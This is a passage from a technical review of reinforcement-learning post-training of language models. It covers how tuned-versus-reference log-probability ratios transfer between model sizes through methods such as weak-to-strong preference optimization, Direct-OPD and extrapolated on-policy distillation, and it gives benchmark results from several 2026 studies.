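Reinforcement learning with the same scorer can have very different effects on different models. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) rewarded several Qwen models only for writing a particular film quote and penalized long responses. Under the KL-regularized objective, training with the same reward and beta should multiply the odds of the quote by about the same factor in every model. The last column gives the factor that the measured probabilities imply.

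| Starting model | Probability before | Probability after | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B | 3.52% | 99.9% | about 27,000 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% | 23 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% | 2.3 |
| Qwen2 1.5B, after supervised tuning on the quote | 7.96% | 92.5% | 143 |

The factors differ because a model must write the quote by chance before training can reward it. In the last row, the same 1.5B model learned the quote once supervised tuning had made it common enough, so the starting probability matters more than the number of parameters. Qwen3 8B, the largest model tested, never wrote the quote and learned nothing. Applying the log-ratio from the 1.5B model that started without supervised tuning to the 7B model would raise the probability of the quote from 3.5% to only 7.7%, while tuning the 7B model directly raised it to 99.9%.

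Clay and colleagues also trained models with random rewards. Every response then has the same average reward, so exact KL-regularized tuning would leave the model unchanged. In practice, training on 100 mathematics prompts improved Qwen2.5-Math 7B on mathematics benchmarks, while a supervised-tuned OLMo 3 model fell from 86% to about 32% on GSM8K. They argue that training on few prompts reinforces whatever the model already tends to write for those prompts. The log-ratio between a real tuned model and its reference can therefore include changes that come from the starting model rather than the scorer.

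The starting model also affects what happens outside the training domain. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 14B and Gemma 3 12B on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved and the other got worse. The models come from different families, and only Gemma had already been instruction-tuned, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of size.

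Their theory uses a simplified model that first picks a reasoning strategy and then writes an answer. As the KL penalty shrinks toward zero, tuning keeps the strategies that training supports most and drops the rest, without changing the relative probabilities of those that remain. How much a training problem supports a strategy on a new problem depends on how similarly the model represents the two problems internally. The theory therefore suggests that if a small and a large model represent the same problems as similar, they keep the same strategies, and their log-ratios for these differ only by a constant for each prompt. Otherwise, they can drop different strategies even with the same data and reward.

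### Direction and magnitude

Two more studies from 2026 transferred log-ratios between model sizes by on-policy distillation, which Feng and colleagues used in their Direct-OPD method. *Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that a 1.5B model gained 24.6 percentage points from the log-ratio of either a 1.5B or a 3B pair, but only 16.8 from that of a 0.5B pair. A 0.5B model gained slightly more from a 1.5B pair than from a pair its own size (23.6 against 22.6 points). The direction of the shift therefore transferred both up and down in size, but the smaller pair's shift was less useful to the larger model.

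A shift can have the right size but the wrong direction. *Rethinking Relative Policy Differences Transfer of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) compares two shifts applied to Qwen3 8B. One is the difference between a reinforcement-learning-tuned 4B model and an untuned 1.7B model, and the other is the difference between an untuned 4B model and the same 1.7B model. The updates were similar in size (0.353 and 0.418 on the paper's measure), but the gains differed substantially, and the pair with the tuned model produced a gain of 25.85 points.

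The evidence on magnitude is less favorable to size invariance. In *From Base Rollouts to RL Reasoning*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied SimpleRL-Zoo pairs of untuned and tuned models, including Qwen2.5 models from 0.5B to 14B. They fitted $\alpha N^{\beta}$ to the number of samples an untuned model needs to solve as many problems as its tuned version solves with $N$ samples. (This $\beta$ is unrelated to the KL penalty.) The exponent depended on the benchmark, but on mathematics the multiplier $\alpha$ varied by a factor of 3 across seven models. Decoding settings and sample counts fitted on the 7B pair predicted the tuned 14B model's scores to within 2.6 points on average, but the error was 11.0 points for the 1.5B model and 10.2 for Llama 3.1 8B. One correction factor per model cut the Llama error to 3.7. These results concern solve rates rather than log-ratios, but they also suggest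 a common pattern whose scale depends on the model.

The training recipe also affects the magnitude of the shift. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) compares two reinforcement-learning recipes on the same untuned Qwen2.5 32B model. One left more than 98% of next-token distributions almost unchanged, while the other, which had no KL penalty, left about 83% unchanged. Akgül and colleagues found that one algorithm changed the top choice of Qwen2.5 7B at 1.0% of positions and another at 4.1%. The first algorithm changed 2.1% of the 1.5B model's top choices, so model size made a twofold difference and the recipe a fourfold one. In a supervised example, Wu and colleagues partly corrected for training their network too briefly by doubling the steering strength, and for training it too long by reducing the strength to 0.75.

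"Size-invariant" is therefore a reasonable description of the general direction of the shift for models of the same family with the same recipe and similar sizes. The evidence is weaker when the sizes differ more, and there is little evidence that the magnitude of the shift is size-invariant, even for models of similar size.

However, models of different sizes can share a reward even if their shifts differ in magnitude at individual tokens. In the division-sign example, one reward gave the same token very different log-ratios at two sizes. Different token-level shifts at different sizes therefore do not rule out a shared reward, and high cosine similarity is not enough to establish one.

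A better test would have both tuned models write responses to the same prompts, then compute each tuned-reference pair's log-ratio for every whole response. If the pairs shared a reward and beta, their log-ratios would differ only by a constant for each prompt. If only beta differs, plotting one pair's log-ratios against the other's gives a straight line for each prompt, and the slope is the strength needed to correct for the difference. The SimpleRL-Zoo checkpoints are public, so researchers could run this test on four sizes without new training.

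## Training a larger model on a smaller pair's ratio

A small pair's log-ratio can also serve as the reward for training a larger model, which then runs without the small pair. The methods differ mainly in whether the training text comes from an existing dataset, the small pair, or the larger model itself.

### Responses from a dataset

Zhu, He and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization*, took responses from existing datasets and trained a large model until its own log-ratio on each response matched the small pair's. Write $\Delta_S$ for the small pair's log-ratio, $\Delta_\theta$ for the log-ratio of the large model in training against its own reference, and $|y|$ for the number of tokens. The loss is

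$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\big(\gamma\, \Delta_\theta(y \mid x) - \Delta_S(y \mid x)\big)^2\right]$$

When the loss is zero, the large model's log-ratio is $1/\gamma$ times the small pair's, so $1/\gamma$ is the strength of the transfer. The dataset needs only one response per prompt, because the small pair supplies the target. Zhu and colleagues found that training worked even on responses marked as rejected in a preference dataset.

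The loss leaves out the constant that depends only on the prompt, which can make the target impossible to reach. In the earlier example with two-token responses, the small pair's log-ratio for AA is 0.827 and the large reference model gives AA a probability of 0.45. Matching the log-ratio would require raising that probability to 1.03. Sequence-level reweighting avoids this by normalizing. With one response per prompt, the loss can usually get close to zero, but each target then includes a constant that carries no information about the response.

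In the main experiment, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model was tuned with DPO, and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 Instruct model was then trained using the log-probability ratio between the tuned model and its reference. The table shows win rates in percent on two chat benchmarks scored by automatic judges.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, before DPO | 5.3 | 2.4 |
| 1.5B, after DPO | 8.9 | 4.0 |
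| 7B, untouched | 30.7 | 39.7 |
| 7B, after DPO on the same data | 32.1 | 39.3 |
| 7B, trained on the small pair's ratio | 47.0 | 49.6 |

The ratio from a much weaker model beat direct tuning by 10 points or more, whereas the last two rows should be about equal if both sizes implied the same reward. DPO had not improved the 0.5-billion-parameter model at all, yet the ratio from that pair still raised the 7B model to 45.0 on Arena-Hard. Zhu and colleagues write that they cannot explain this amplification. Part of the explanation could be that the large model was tuned more strongly, since a judge does not penalize a model for moving far from its reference. In a separate dialogue test, the setting that beat DPO was $\gamma = 0.1$, which trains the large model toward ten times the small pair's log-ratio.

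A simpler test used a known reward of 0 for a summary 20 to 30 units long and −1 for any other. The 7B model trained on the 1.5B pair's ratio kept its summaries within this range about as often as a 7B model tuned with PPO on the known reward. However, models of the two sizes can differ little on a rule about length.

The chat results have not held up well elsewhere. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026) used Zhu and colleagues' method as a baseline, with 3-billion-parameter pairs. The method lowered the average of four win rates from 35.2 to 25.6 for Qwen2.5 7B Instruct and from 26.5 to 18.1 for Llama 3 8B Instruct. Baselines often get less careful tuning than the new method, so the true effect may lie between these results and the original ones.

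### Responses from the small pair

*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* uses the ratio to write the training text. At each step, the small pair gives a next token $v$ the score

$$\log \pi_{\mathrm{tuned}}(v \mid s) - c\, \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(v \mid s)$$

With $c = 0$ this is ordinary sampling from the small tuned model, and with $c = 1$ only the log-ratio is used. Values of $c$ between 0.5 and 0.7 worked best. A cutoff removes tokens that are far less likely under the tuned model than its most likely token, which prevents an extreme log-ratio from promoting nonsense. The large model is first trained on these responses with supervised tuning, then with DPO, where the small pair's response is preferred and the large model's own sample is rejected.

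Subtracting the reference model raised the averages substantially. Supervised tuning on ordinary samples from the tuned 3B model only moved Qwen2.5 7B Instruct from 35.2 to 35.9. The same tuning on contrastive samples brought it to 48.0, and the DPO round raised this to 52.7. Llama 3 8B Instruct averaged 27.2 after tuning on ordinary samples, 36.7 after tuning on contrastive samples and 41.6 after DPO.

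The gains shrank as the size gap grew, with a 7B model improving more with a 7B pair than with a 1.5B pair. In the main results, Qwen2.5 3B gained 22.7 points from its own ratio and Qwen2.5 7B gained 17.5 from the 3B pair's ratio, but in the Llama family the larger model gained more (15.1 points against 12.8).

The shrinking gain is only weak evidence that the reward differs between sizes, because the small models also generate the training text. A 1.5B pair's ratio may be a good reward even if the pair generates poor answers for a 7B model to copy. The DPO round also treats the small pair's response as always better than the large model's own, which becomes less plausible as the size gap widens.

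### Responses from the larger model

In Feng and colleagues' method, Direct-OPD (direct on-policy distillation), the larger model, called the student, trains on text it writes itself. The student answers a mathematics problem, stopping after at most 2,048 tokens, and no step checks whether the answer is correct. At every prefix of the answer, both small models score the student's 16 most probable next tokens. Each token's log-ratio, weighted by the student's probability for that token, determines how much the update raises or lowers the token's probability. A KL penalty limits how far the student drifts from its starting checkpoint.

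Feng and colleagues start from an idealized objective for whole responses. With $\pi_L$ for the student's starting checkpoint and $\lambda$ for the weight of the penalty, it is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\Delta_S(y \mid x)\right] - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_L)$$

The larger model is trained on the usual KL-regularized objective, with the small pair's log-ratio $\Delta_S$ as the reward, so the optimum is proportional to $\pi_L(y \mid x)\, e^{\Delta_S(y \mid x)/\lambda}$. This reweights whole sequences with strength $1/\lambda$, and it equals direct tuning if the two sizes share a reward and the strength is right.

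The objective that the code optimizes is different. It credits each token with its own log-ratio, $\delta_S(v \mid s)$, and ignores the log-ratios that later tokens will earn. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every Token Is Worth Distilling*, write the KL penalty prefix by prefix as well. At each prefix the student then solves

$$\max_{\pi(\cdot \mid s)}\; \sum_v \pi(v \mid s)\, \delta_S(v \mid s) - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s) \,\|\, \pi_L(\cdot \mid s)\big)$$

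This objective has the same form, with next tokens in place of responses. Its optimum is proportional to $\pi_L(v \mid s)\, e^{\delta_S(v \mid s)/\lambda}$, normalized over the vocabulary. This is token-by-token addition of $\delta_S$ to the larger model's log-probabilities, with a strength of $1/\lambda$. The optimum does not depend on which prefixes the student visits, as long as the student can fit the next-token distribution at each prefix separately.

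Direct-OPD in this form therefore trains the student to match the result of adding logits, so it has the same local-normalization error. Crediting each token with the later log-ratios as well would remove the error.

Yu and colleagues make the connection explicit. They call the result of token-by-token addition a proxy teacher and train the student to minimize its KL divergence from that teacher on text the student writes. Writing out this divergence and multiplying it by $\lambda = 1/\alpha$ gives

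$$\lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{add}}) = \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_L) - \sum_v \pi(v \mid s)\, \delta_S(v \mid s) + \lambda \log N(s)$$

where $N(s)$ is the normalizing sum for the prefix. The last term does not depend on the student, so minimizing this divergence is the same problem as the prefix-by-prefix objective above. With a 4B pair, their method raised Qwen3 8B's average on four mathematics benchmarks from 17.0% to 51.8%, slightly above the tuned 4B model's 48.8%. On code, the student rose from 57.6% to 60.9% and stayed just below the small tuned model's 61.5%.

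Training, unlike decoding, can also generalize the shift beyond the prefixes where the small models scored it. Feng and colleagues trained Qwen3 1.7B on answers cut off at about 2,000 tokens, then examined its predictions on 64 fixed texts of up to about 16,000 tokens. Its predictions had moved toward those of the small tuned model over the whole length of the texts.

### Results and cost on mathematics

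The main small pair was R1-Distill-1.5B, a reasoning model from DeepSeek, and JustRL-1.5B, which another group trained from it with reinforcement learning. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the AIME competitions, with 32 attempts at each problem.

| Model | AIME 2024, before | AIME 2024, after | AIME 2025, before | AIME 2025, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small pair (before and after reinforcement learning) | 28.5 | 51.3 | 24.0 | 37.5 |
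| Qwen3 1.7B | 48.3 | 58.3 | 36.8 | 43.2 |
| R1-Distill-7B | 56.7 | 63.1 | 40.5 | 48.8 |
| Qwen3 4B | 72.5 | 77.6 | 65.6 | 68.8 |

R1-Distill-7B and Qwen3 4B both improved when trained on the ratio, even though they were already better than the small tuned model. Ordinary on-policy distillation, which trains the student to match the small tuned model itself, lowered R1-Distill-7B's AIME 2024 score from 56.7 to about 50, close to the tuned model's 51.3. Both methods use the same tuned model, so the difference comes from the ratio's use of the reference model.

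A student could also improve by becoming somewhat more like the small tuned model. Feng and colleagues tested this by tracking how often the student's most probable tokens were also the small tuned model's. The overlap rose for R1-Distill-7B, which reasons in the same style as the small pair. It stayed lower for the Qwen students, although they also improved.

Zhao and colleagues repeated the experiment on 93 newer competition problems, which is useful because each AIME has only 30. They used the JustRL pair and a second 1.5B pair, Nemotron and its tuned version QuestA. The table shows the students' starting accuracy and their gains from Direct-OPD in percentage points.

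| Student | Starting accuracy | Gain, JustRL pair | Gain, QuestA pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 31.3 | 5.1 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 52.0 | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 55.4 | 1.1 | 0.0 |
| R1-Distill-7B | 35.6 | 4.9 | 2.0 |

Within the Qwen3 family, the gain falls toward zero as the student gets larger. Size cannot be the only reason, because R1-Distill-7B gained far more than Qwen3 8B. The stronger students may have less to learn from a reward derived from training a 1.5B model.

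Feng and colleagues also compared the total training time of the two routes to a better R1-Distill-7B. Running 1,500 steps of reinforcement learning on the 1.5B model took about 160 hours on 32 GPUs, and the transfer added about 4 hours on 8 GPUs. The same number of steps on the 7B model took about 320 hours. The small-model route took about half the time, and from step 600 onward it also gave higher AIME 2025 accuracy than direct training had reached after a similar time. The checkpoint from step 300 transferred less well. The same pair can train further students in about 4 hours each, so the saving grows with each one. Because the comparison used the same number of steps for both models, it doesn't show how good the 7B model would become with longer direct training.

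In a second comparison, Feng and colleagues ran 100 steps of reinforcement learning on Qwen3 1.7B and transferred the result to Qwen3 4B. The 4B model reached 63.5% on AIME 2025, the same level it reached when trained directly with reinforcement learning. Of the experiments, this one comes closest to matching the prediction of a shared reward, but two models can be equally accurate while assigning different probabilities.

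The derivation behind the method does not show that Feng and colleagues' log-ratios recover the answer checker's reward, because their own reinforcement-learning runs had a KL weight of zero. The accuracy gains are the evidence that the log-ratios partly resemble that reward.

### Where the signal breaks down

The two checkpoints do not determine the scale of the reward, so the best $\lambda$ is not known in advance. Feng and colleagues tried several fixed values, and the best one differed between pairs and students, so they adjust $\lambda$ during training. After each batch, they average the log-ratio over the student's candidate tokens, weighted by the student's probabilities, and raise $\lambda$ by 1% if the average is positive or lower it by 1% if it is negative. They keep $\lambda$ between 0.5 and 2.5, which corresponds to strengths from 2 down to 0.4.

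This rule pulls the average log-ratio toward zero, but the average at the optimum is generally not zero. At the first token of the two-token example, the log-ratios of A and B are 0.357 and −0.560, and their average is zero when the student begins with A 61.1% of the time. Addition would give 71.4% and exact tuning 78.7%. The rule seems to guard against drifting too far, but it does not estimate the missing scale. Reward extrapolation, which deliberately uses a strength above 1, also raises the question of how to set the scale.

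A higher average log-ratio did not reliably come with better accuracy. In some sweeps over $\lambda$, the runs with the highest average scored worse on AIME, and in others they scored best. Feng and colleagues suspect that a persistently high average means the student has drifted into text to which both small models assign low probability. Off-distribution error can make the log-ratio large but uninformative on such text.

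Training on longer text lowered the student's score. After 40 steps with a limit of 6,000 tokens, the student had moved further toward the small tuned model than with a limit of 2,000, but its average over the two AIME competitions was 45.6, compared with 48.8. This is probably because the small models' ratio becomes unreliable late in a long answer that neither of them would have written. Errors in the student's own reasoning also accumulate in later tokens, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the text's length from that of its quality.

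### Positions where the small models barely changed

Zhao and colleagues traced part of the problem to the form of the ratio. Raising a token's probability from 0.3 to 0.6 and raising it from 0.0001 to 0.0002 both give a log-ratio of 0.69. Direct-OPD weights the log-ratio by the student's probability for the token and does not account for how low the small models' probabilities are. If the student gives a high probability to a token that both small models give almost none, a tiny change in the small models' probabilities produces as large an update as a big change with the same log-ratio.

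An exactly tuned model's log-ratio gives the advantage of every token, even rare ones. But reinforcement learning seldom samples rare tokens, so training does little to keep their log-ratios accurate.

Zhao and colleagues find the positions where tuning changed the small model most by computing the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two small models' predictions. This is the average of each distribution's KL divergence from their midpoint, and it ranges from zero for identical predictions to about 0.69. They keep the 10% of positions with the highest divergence in each response and drop both the reward and the KL penalty everywhere else. This reuses probabilities that Direct-OPD already needs, so it requires no extra passes through the models.

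Across the eight combinations of pair and student, average accuracy on the 93 newer problems rose from 46.36% with Direct-OPD to 47.31%. Seven combinations improved and one tied. The gain of 0.95 points is small (95% confidence interval 0.40 to 1.54) and clearest for the QuestA pair.

In a controlled experiment with Qwen3 1.7B, Zhao and colleagues sorted the positions of each response into ten equal groups by divergence and trained a separate student on each group.

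| Positions used in training | Peak average on AIME 2024 and 2025 |
|---|---|
| None (starting student) | 43.0 |
| All | 51.3 |
| Random 10% | 51.2 |
| 10% with the highest divergence | 52.9 |

Training on a random tenth of the positions worked almost as well as training on all of them, so Direct-OPD's signal is highly redundant. The log-ratios did harm where the small models had barely changed. Students trained on the three groups of positions with the least change ended below their starting point, and those trained on the lowest two collapsed.

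Filtering by divergence also removes positions where a log-ratio is large but little probability has moved. In one answer, reinforcement learning had cut the small model's probability of the digit "5" from 0.12 to 0.00002. The resulting log-ratio of −8.7 was the largest in size among 8,192 positions, but only 12% of the probability had moved, so Zhao and colleagues' rule drops the position. At the exact optimum of training with a KL penalty and rewards between 0 and 1, no token's log-ratio can exceed $1/\beta$ in size, so a value of 8.7 would require a $\beta$ below 0.12. Reinforcement learning without a KL penalty has no such limit, and it can push a token's probability toward zero for as long as training continues.

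### Changes that reversed during training

*Waypoint-OPD* uses a third checkpoint of the small model to weight each log-ratio. The three checkpoints are Qwen3 4B before reinforcement learning, after 600 steps and after 1,200 steps. At each prefix, the method splits the log-ratio at the middle checkpoint into an early and a late part, subtracts each part's average, and computes the cosine similarity between the two over the student's likely tokens. A similarity of 1 leaves the log-ratio unchanged, smaller positive values shrink it, and zero or negative values remove it. A batch-wide factor then compensates for the average shrinkage.

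The reward reading gives a reason to distrust reversals. Suppose that the scorer gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and that the middle and final checkpoints are exact optima for two values of beta, with the final one smaller. Up to a constant for the prefix, a token's log-ratio at either checkpoint is then

$$\log\big(1 + p\,(e^{1/\beta} - 1)\big)$$

where $p$ is the reference model's chance of finishing correctly after the token. Let beta fall from 1 to 0.5. A token with $p = 0.8$ gains 0.57 on a token with $p = 0.2$ in the early part and another 0.42 in the late part. Both parts always favour the token with the higher $p$, so a run on this path would never have a negative similarity. A reversal shows that the run left the path, and the final log-ratio at that prefix is then a poor guide to the reward.

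The table shows average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks for three students, the largest of which is a mixture-of-experts model. Reinforcement learning raised the small model's own accuracy from 24.8% to 56.1%.

| Student | Untrained | Imitating the tuned 4B model | Direct-OPD | Waypoint-OPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 26.0 | 51.0 | 54.0 | 56.1 |
| Qwen3 14B | 27.3 | 56.2 | 57.6 | 59.2 |
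| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 28.0 | 51.2 | 56.0 | 57.9 |

The extra checkpoint added 1.6 to 2.2 points to Direct-OPD on mathematics and 1.2 to 2.7 on code. For the 8B student, switching off the agreement rule lowered the average from 56.1 to 53.5. Shuffling the weights among prefixes lowered it further, to 51.2, so the benefit depends on identifying the right prefixes. The batch-wide factor contributed part of the gain, since the average was 55.2 without it.

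All three students ended within about 3 points of the small tuned model, whatever their size. A larger model that shares the small model's reward should usually end up better than the small one, because it starts with more knowledge. Before training, though, the students scored only 1 to 3 points above the untrained 4B model, and the experiment did not include a directly tuned 14B or 30B model. The ratio may therefore have transferred most of the improvement that direct tuning would have produced, or much less.

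### Adding the ratio to an answer checker

*Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (Park, Bae and colleagues, 2026) compared these methods with ordinary reinforcement learning on an 8B student, using small 4B pairs. The tasks were AIME 2024, knights-and-knaves logic puzzles, and string manipulation. Each score averages five checkpoints over 150 training steps, so it reflects learning speed as well as final performance.

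| Training of the 8B student | AIME 2024 | Knights and knaves | Strings | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.6 | 11.0 | 3.0 | 13.2 |
| Reinforcement learning with an answer checker | 46.6 | 54.2 | 35.5 | 45.4 |
| Imitating the tuned 4B model | 46.9 | 55.0 | 35.1 | 45.7 |
| Direct-OPD | 35.0 | 49.2 | 29.2 | 37.8 |
| Yu and colleagues' proxy teacher | 53.0 | 59.5 | 35.2 | 49.2 |
| Park and colleagues' method | 66.9 | 73.3 | 42.2 | 60.8 |

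Direct-OPD did worse than direct reinforcement learning here, and worse than imitation, which it had beaten in the other comparisons. The 150 training steps may be too few, since Feng and colleagues' standard run lasts 300. The 11-point gap between Direct-OPD and the proxy teacher is harder to attribute to the implied reward, because the two methods have the same optimum at equal strength. The gap more likely comes from the strength, the estimate of the update, or the number of steps. Scores from a single training recipe are therefore an unreliable measure of how good a small pair's reward is.

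Park and colleagues' own method keeps the answer checker and uses the small pair only to adjust the student's updates. It computes the change that reinforcement learning would make to the student's logits and splits it into a part along the direction of the small pair's shift and a part perpendicular to it. It multiplies the first part by 1.5 and leaves the second unchanged. A wrong small pair can distort the updates but cannot create one, since the method changes nothing where the checker gives no signal. However, the large model must again write many answers for the checker to score, so much of the saving in computation disappears.

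The direction of the small pair's shift was useful even when the small model performed poorly. A 4B checkpoint that solved 29% of the knights-and-knaves puzzles helped the 8B student reach about 88%. As training went on, the student's updates became closer to perpendicular to the small pair's shift, which suggests that the larger model was increasingly learning things the small model's training had not covered.

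After a gradual start, the method also strengthens updates that point directly against the small pair's shift. If the log-ratio were simply the larger model's reward, strengthening these updates should make the results worse. Park and colleagues' results are therefore stronger evidence that the shift identifies important token choices than that its sign is right for the larger model.

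## How the choice of reference and scale changes the implied reward

Direct-OPD and related methods use the small model before tuning as the reference, and they set the strength of the transfer by trial and error or a rule of thumb. The tuned model determines neither choice. Any model with the same vocabulary could serve as the reference, and each would imply a different reward for the same tuned model.

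### Imitation as training on a reward

Ordinary on-policy distillation uses no reference and only reduces the student's KL divergence from a teacher, usually a larger or better-trained model. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, add and subtract the log-probability under a third model:

$$-\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_T) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi_T(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] - \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

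The right-hand side is the KL-regularized objective with the teacher's log-ratio as the reward and a beta of 1. The equation holds for any reference. If the teacher is its own reference, every response has a reward of zero and only the KL penalty remains. If the reference gives every next token the same probability, a token's reward is its log-probability under the teacher plus a constant. All these choices of reference lead to the same student, so successful imitation is not evidence for any particular reward.

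The reference starts to matter when the reward and the penalty have different weights. Yang and colleagues multiply the reward by a factor $\lambda$, which equals $1/\beta$. (In the Direct-OPD objective, $\lambda$ multiplied the penalty instead.) They call this generalized on-policy distillation, or G-OPD. By the usual algebra, the optimum is

$$\pi_\lambda(y \mid x) \propto \pi_T(y \mid x)^{\lambda}\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)^{1-\lambda}$$

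With $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, the student moves from the reference toward the teacher and ends up between them. With $\lambda$ above 1, it continues past the teacher in the same direction. Yang and colleagues call this reward extrapolation and name the method ExOPD. The objective equals imitation of the teacher plus $\lambda - 1$ times the log-ratio, so at $\lambda = 1.25$ the reference affects training only through a log-ratio with weight 0.25.

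If the teacher is the exact optimum for some reward, tuned from this reference with a given beta, then $\pi_\lambda$ is the optimum for the same reward with beta divided by $\lambda$, so $\lambda = 2$ halves the penalty. This holds for whole responses, but Yang and colleagues credit each token with only its own log-ratio, so the extrapolation happens one token at a time. In the earlier example with two-token responses, tuning raised the small model's probability of a first A from 0.5 to 0.714. Doubling the strength token by token gives 0.862, while tuning again with half the beta gives 0.895. Local-normalization error is zero at $\lambda = 1$ but not at other strengths, even when all the models are the same size and the reference is the right one.

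### One teacher, two references

Suppose a prompt asks for the capital of Australia, and the next token can be "Canberra", "the" (as in "the city of Canberra") or "Sydney". The teacher is a large tuned model, and its own reference is the same model before tuning. The student is a small model that often gets the capital wrong. The probabilities in this example are invented.

| Next token | Teacher | Teacher's own reference | Student at the start | Log-ratio against own reference | Log-ratio against student |
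|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Canberra" | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.30 | −0.13 | 0.85 |
| "the" | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.92 | −0.18 |
| "Sydney" | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.40 | −0.69 | −2.08 |

Tuning made the teacher more likely to answer with a full phrase, so "the" has the highest log-ratio when the reference is the teacher's own. "Canberra" has the highest log-ratio, and "the" has a negative one, when the reference is the student's starting model instead.

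*Composing What Each Teacher Learned* (2026) splits the teacher's log-ratio against the student exactly into the teacher's shift from its own reference plus the difference between that reference and the student. For "Canberra" this is −0.13 + 0.98 = 0.85. Tuning lowered the token's probability, so the reward comes entirely from the difference in model size. The split also explains why imitating the small tuned model made R1-Distill-7B worse at mathematics. With the student as the reference, the implied reward included the small model's weaknesses as well as what it had gained from tuning.

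The next table shows the probabilities that each reference gives the student as a target.

| Next token | Own reference, λ = 0.5 | Own reference, λ = 2 | Either reference, λ = 1 | Student as reference, λ = 0.5 | Student as reference, λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Canberra" | 0.766 | 0.485 | 0.700 | 0.525 | 0.884 |
| "the" | 0.162 | 0.495 | 0.250 | 0.314 | 0.113 |
| "Sydney" | 0.072 | 0.020 | 0.050 | 0.162 | 0.003 |

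The targets agree at $\lambda = 1$ and differ sharply at $\lambda = 2$. Using the student as the reference happens to work well in this example because the difference due to model size is knowledge that the student lacks. But this choice would amplify a difference in wording just as strongly, and neither difference is part of the reward that the teacher's tuning optimized.

### Experiments with different references

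Yang and colleagues first used models of the same size. They tuned Qwen3 4B with reinforcement learning, once on mathematics and once on code, and distilled each tuned model back into the original, which also served as the reference. Accuracy and response length rose steadily as $\lambda$ increased from 0 to 1. The best value was 1.25, and 1.5 was worse.

On four mathematics benchmarks, the untuned model averaged 15.4%, the teacher 46.0%, the student trained by imitation 46.5%, and the student trained by extrapolation ($\lambda = 1.25$) 48.0%. On code, the teacher scored 61.2%, the imitation student 60.8%, and the extrapolated student 62.1%. Another 100 steps of reinforcement learning raised the mathematics teacher's score only to 46.9%. With a teacher trained for 1,200 steps, the extrapolated student's lead over its teacher on mathematics shrank from 2.0 points to 0.3, as one would expect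 if extrapolation mostly continues a training run that stopped early.

They call the log-ratio in this setting "exactly the implicit reward". But they ran reinforcement learning with a KL weight of zero, so, as with Feng and colleagues' small pairs, the log-ratio does not necessarily match the answer checker's reward.

The teacher for large-to-small distillation was Qwen3 30B-A3B, whose version before reinforcement learning was not available. With the student's starting model as the reference, a 1.7B student scored 25.4% at $\lambda = 1.25$, up from 23.1% with imitation, and a 4B student scored 45.3%, up from 42.6%. To compare references, Yang and colleagues then used their own tuned 4B models as teachers for a 1.7B student. Subtracting the log-probabilities of the 4B model from before reinforcement learning worked better than subtracting those of the student's starting model, on both mathematics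 and code. This method, which they call reward correction, takes more computation because the larger reference must also score every response.

Heo, Hwang and colleagues (2026) show in *On-Policy Delta Distillation* that the choice of reference can change the sign of a token's reward. They wrote three short solutions with deliberate mistakes, such as water turning into steam as it cools below zero, and scored each token with a 1.7B student, a tuned 4B teacher and the untuned 4B model. On "into steam", the teacher's log-ratio was positive against the student and negative against the untuned model. If, say, the student gives a wrong token a probability of 0.0001, the teacher 0.001 and the untuned model 0.01, the teacher's log-ratio is +2.3 against the student and −2.3 against the untuned model. Training the student to imitate the teacher would make the mistake more likely, even though tuning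 had made the teacher less likely to write it.

A log-ratio can give style a lot of weight even when the reference is well matched to the tuned model. In *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned*, Fang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) compared a tuned 4B teacher with a 1.7B student on 8,192 mathematics responses. The average size of the log-ratio was 1.23 at style tokens, such as connecting phrases and formatting, and 0.35 at mathematical tokens, so it was 3.5 times as large at style tokens. When they compared the student with its own pretrained version, it was 4.1 times as large, because tuning itself changes style tokens most.

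Their own method uses the student's log-ratio against its pretrained version as the reward, and keeps a token's reward only where the teacher agrees with its sign. Averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, it beat imitation by 7.8 to 10.4 points in all five combinations of teacher and student. Without the teacher's check, every answer shrank to between 5 and 13 tokens and accuracy fell to zero, because training kept amplifying whatever had already set the student apart from its pretrained version.

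### What a strength above 1 amplifies

A log-ratio can be large for a token that the teacher rarely produces. Suppose the reference gives a token a probability of 0.0001 and the teacher gives it 0.01. Imitation ($\lambda = 1$) keeps it at 1%. The target gives it 3% at $\lambda = 1.25$, 9% at 1.5, and 50% at 2. If the teacher's 1% is an accident of training, the flaw is harmless at $\lambda = 1$, but at $\lambda = 2$ it appears in half of the student's answers.

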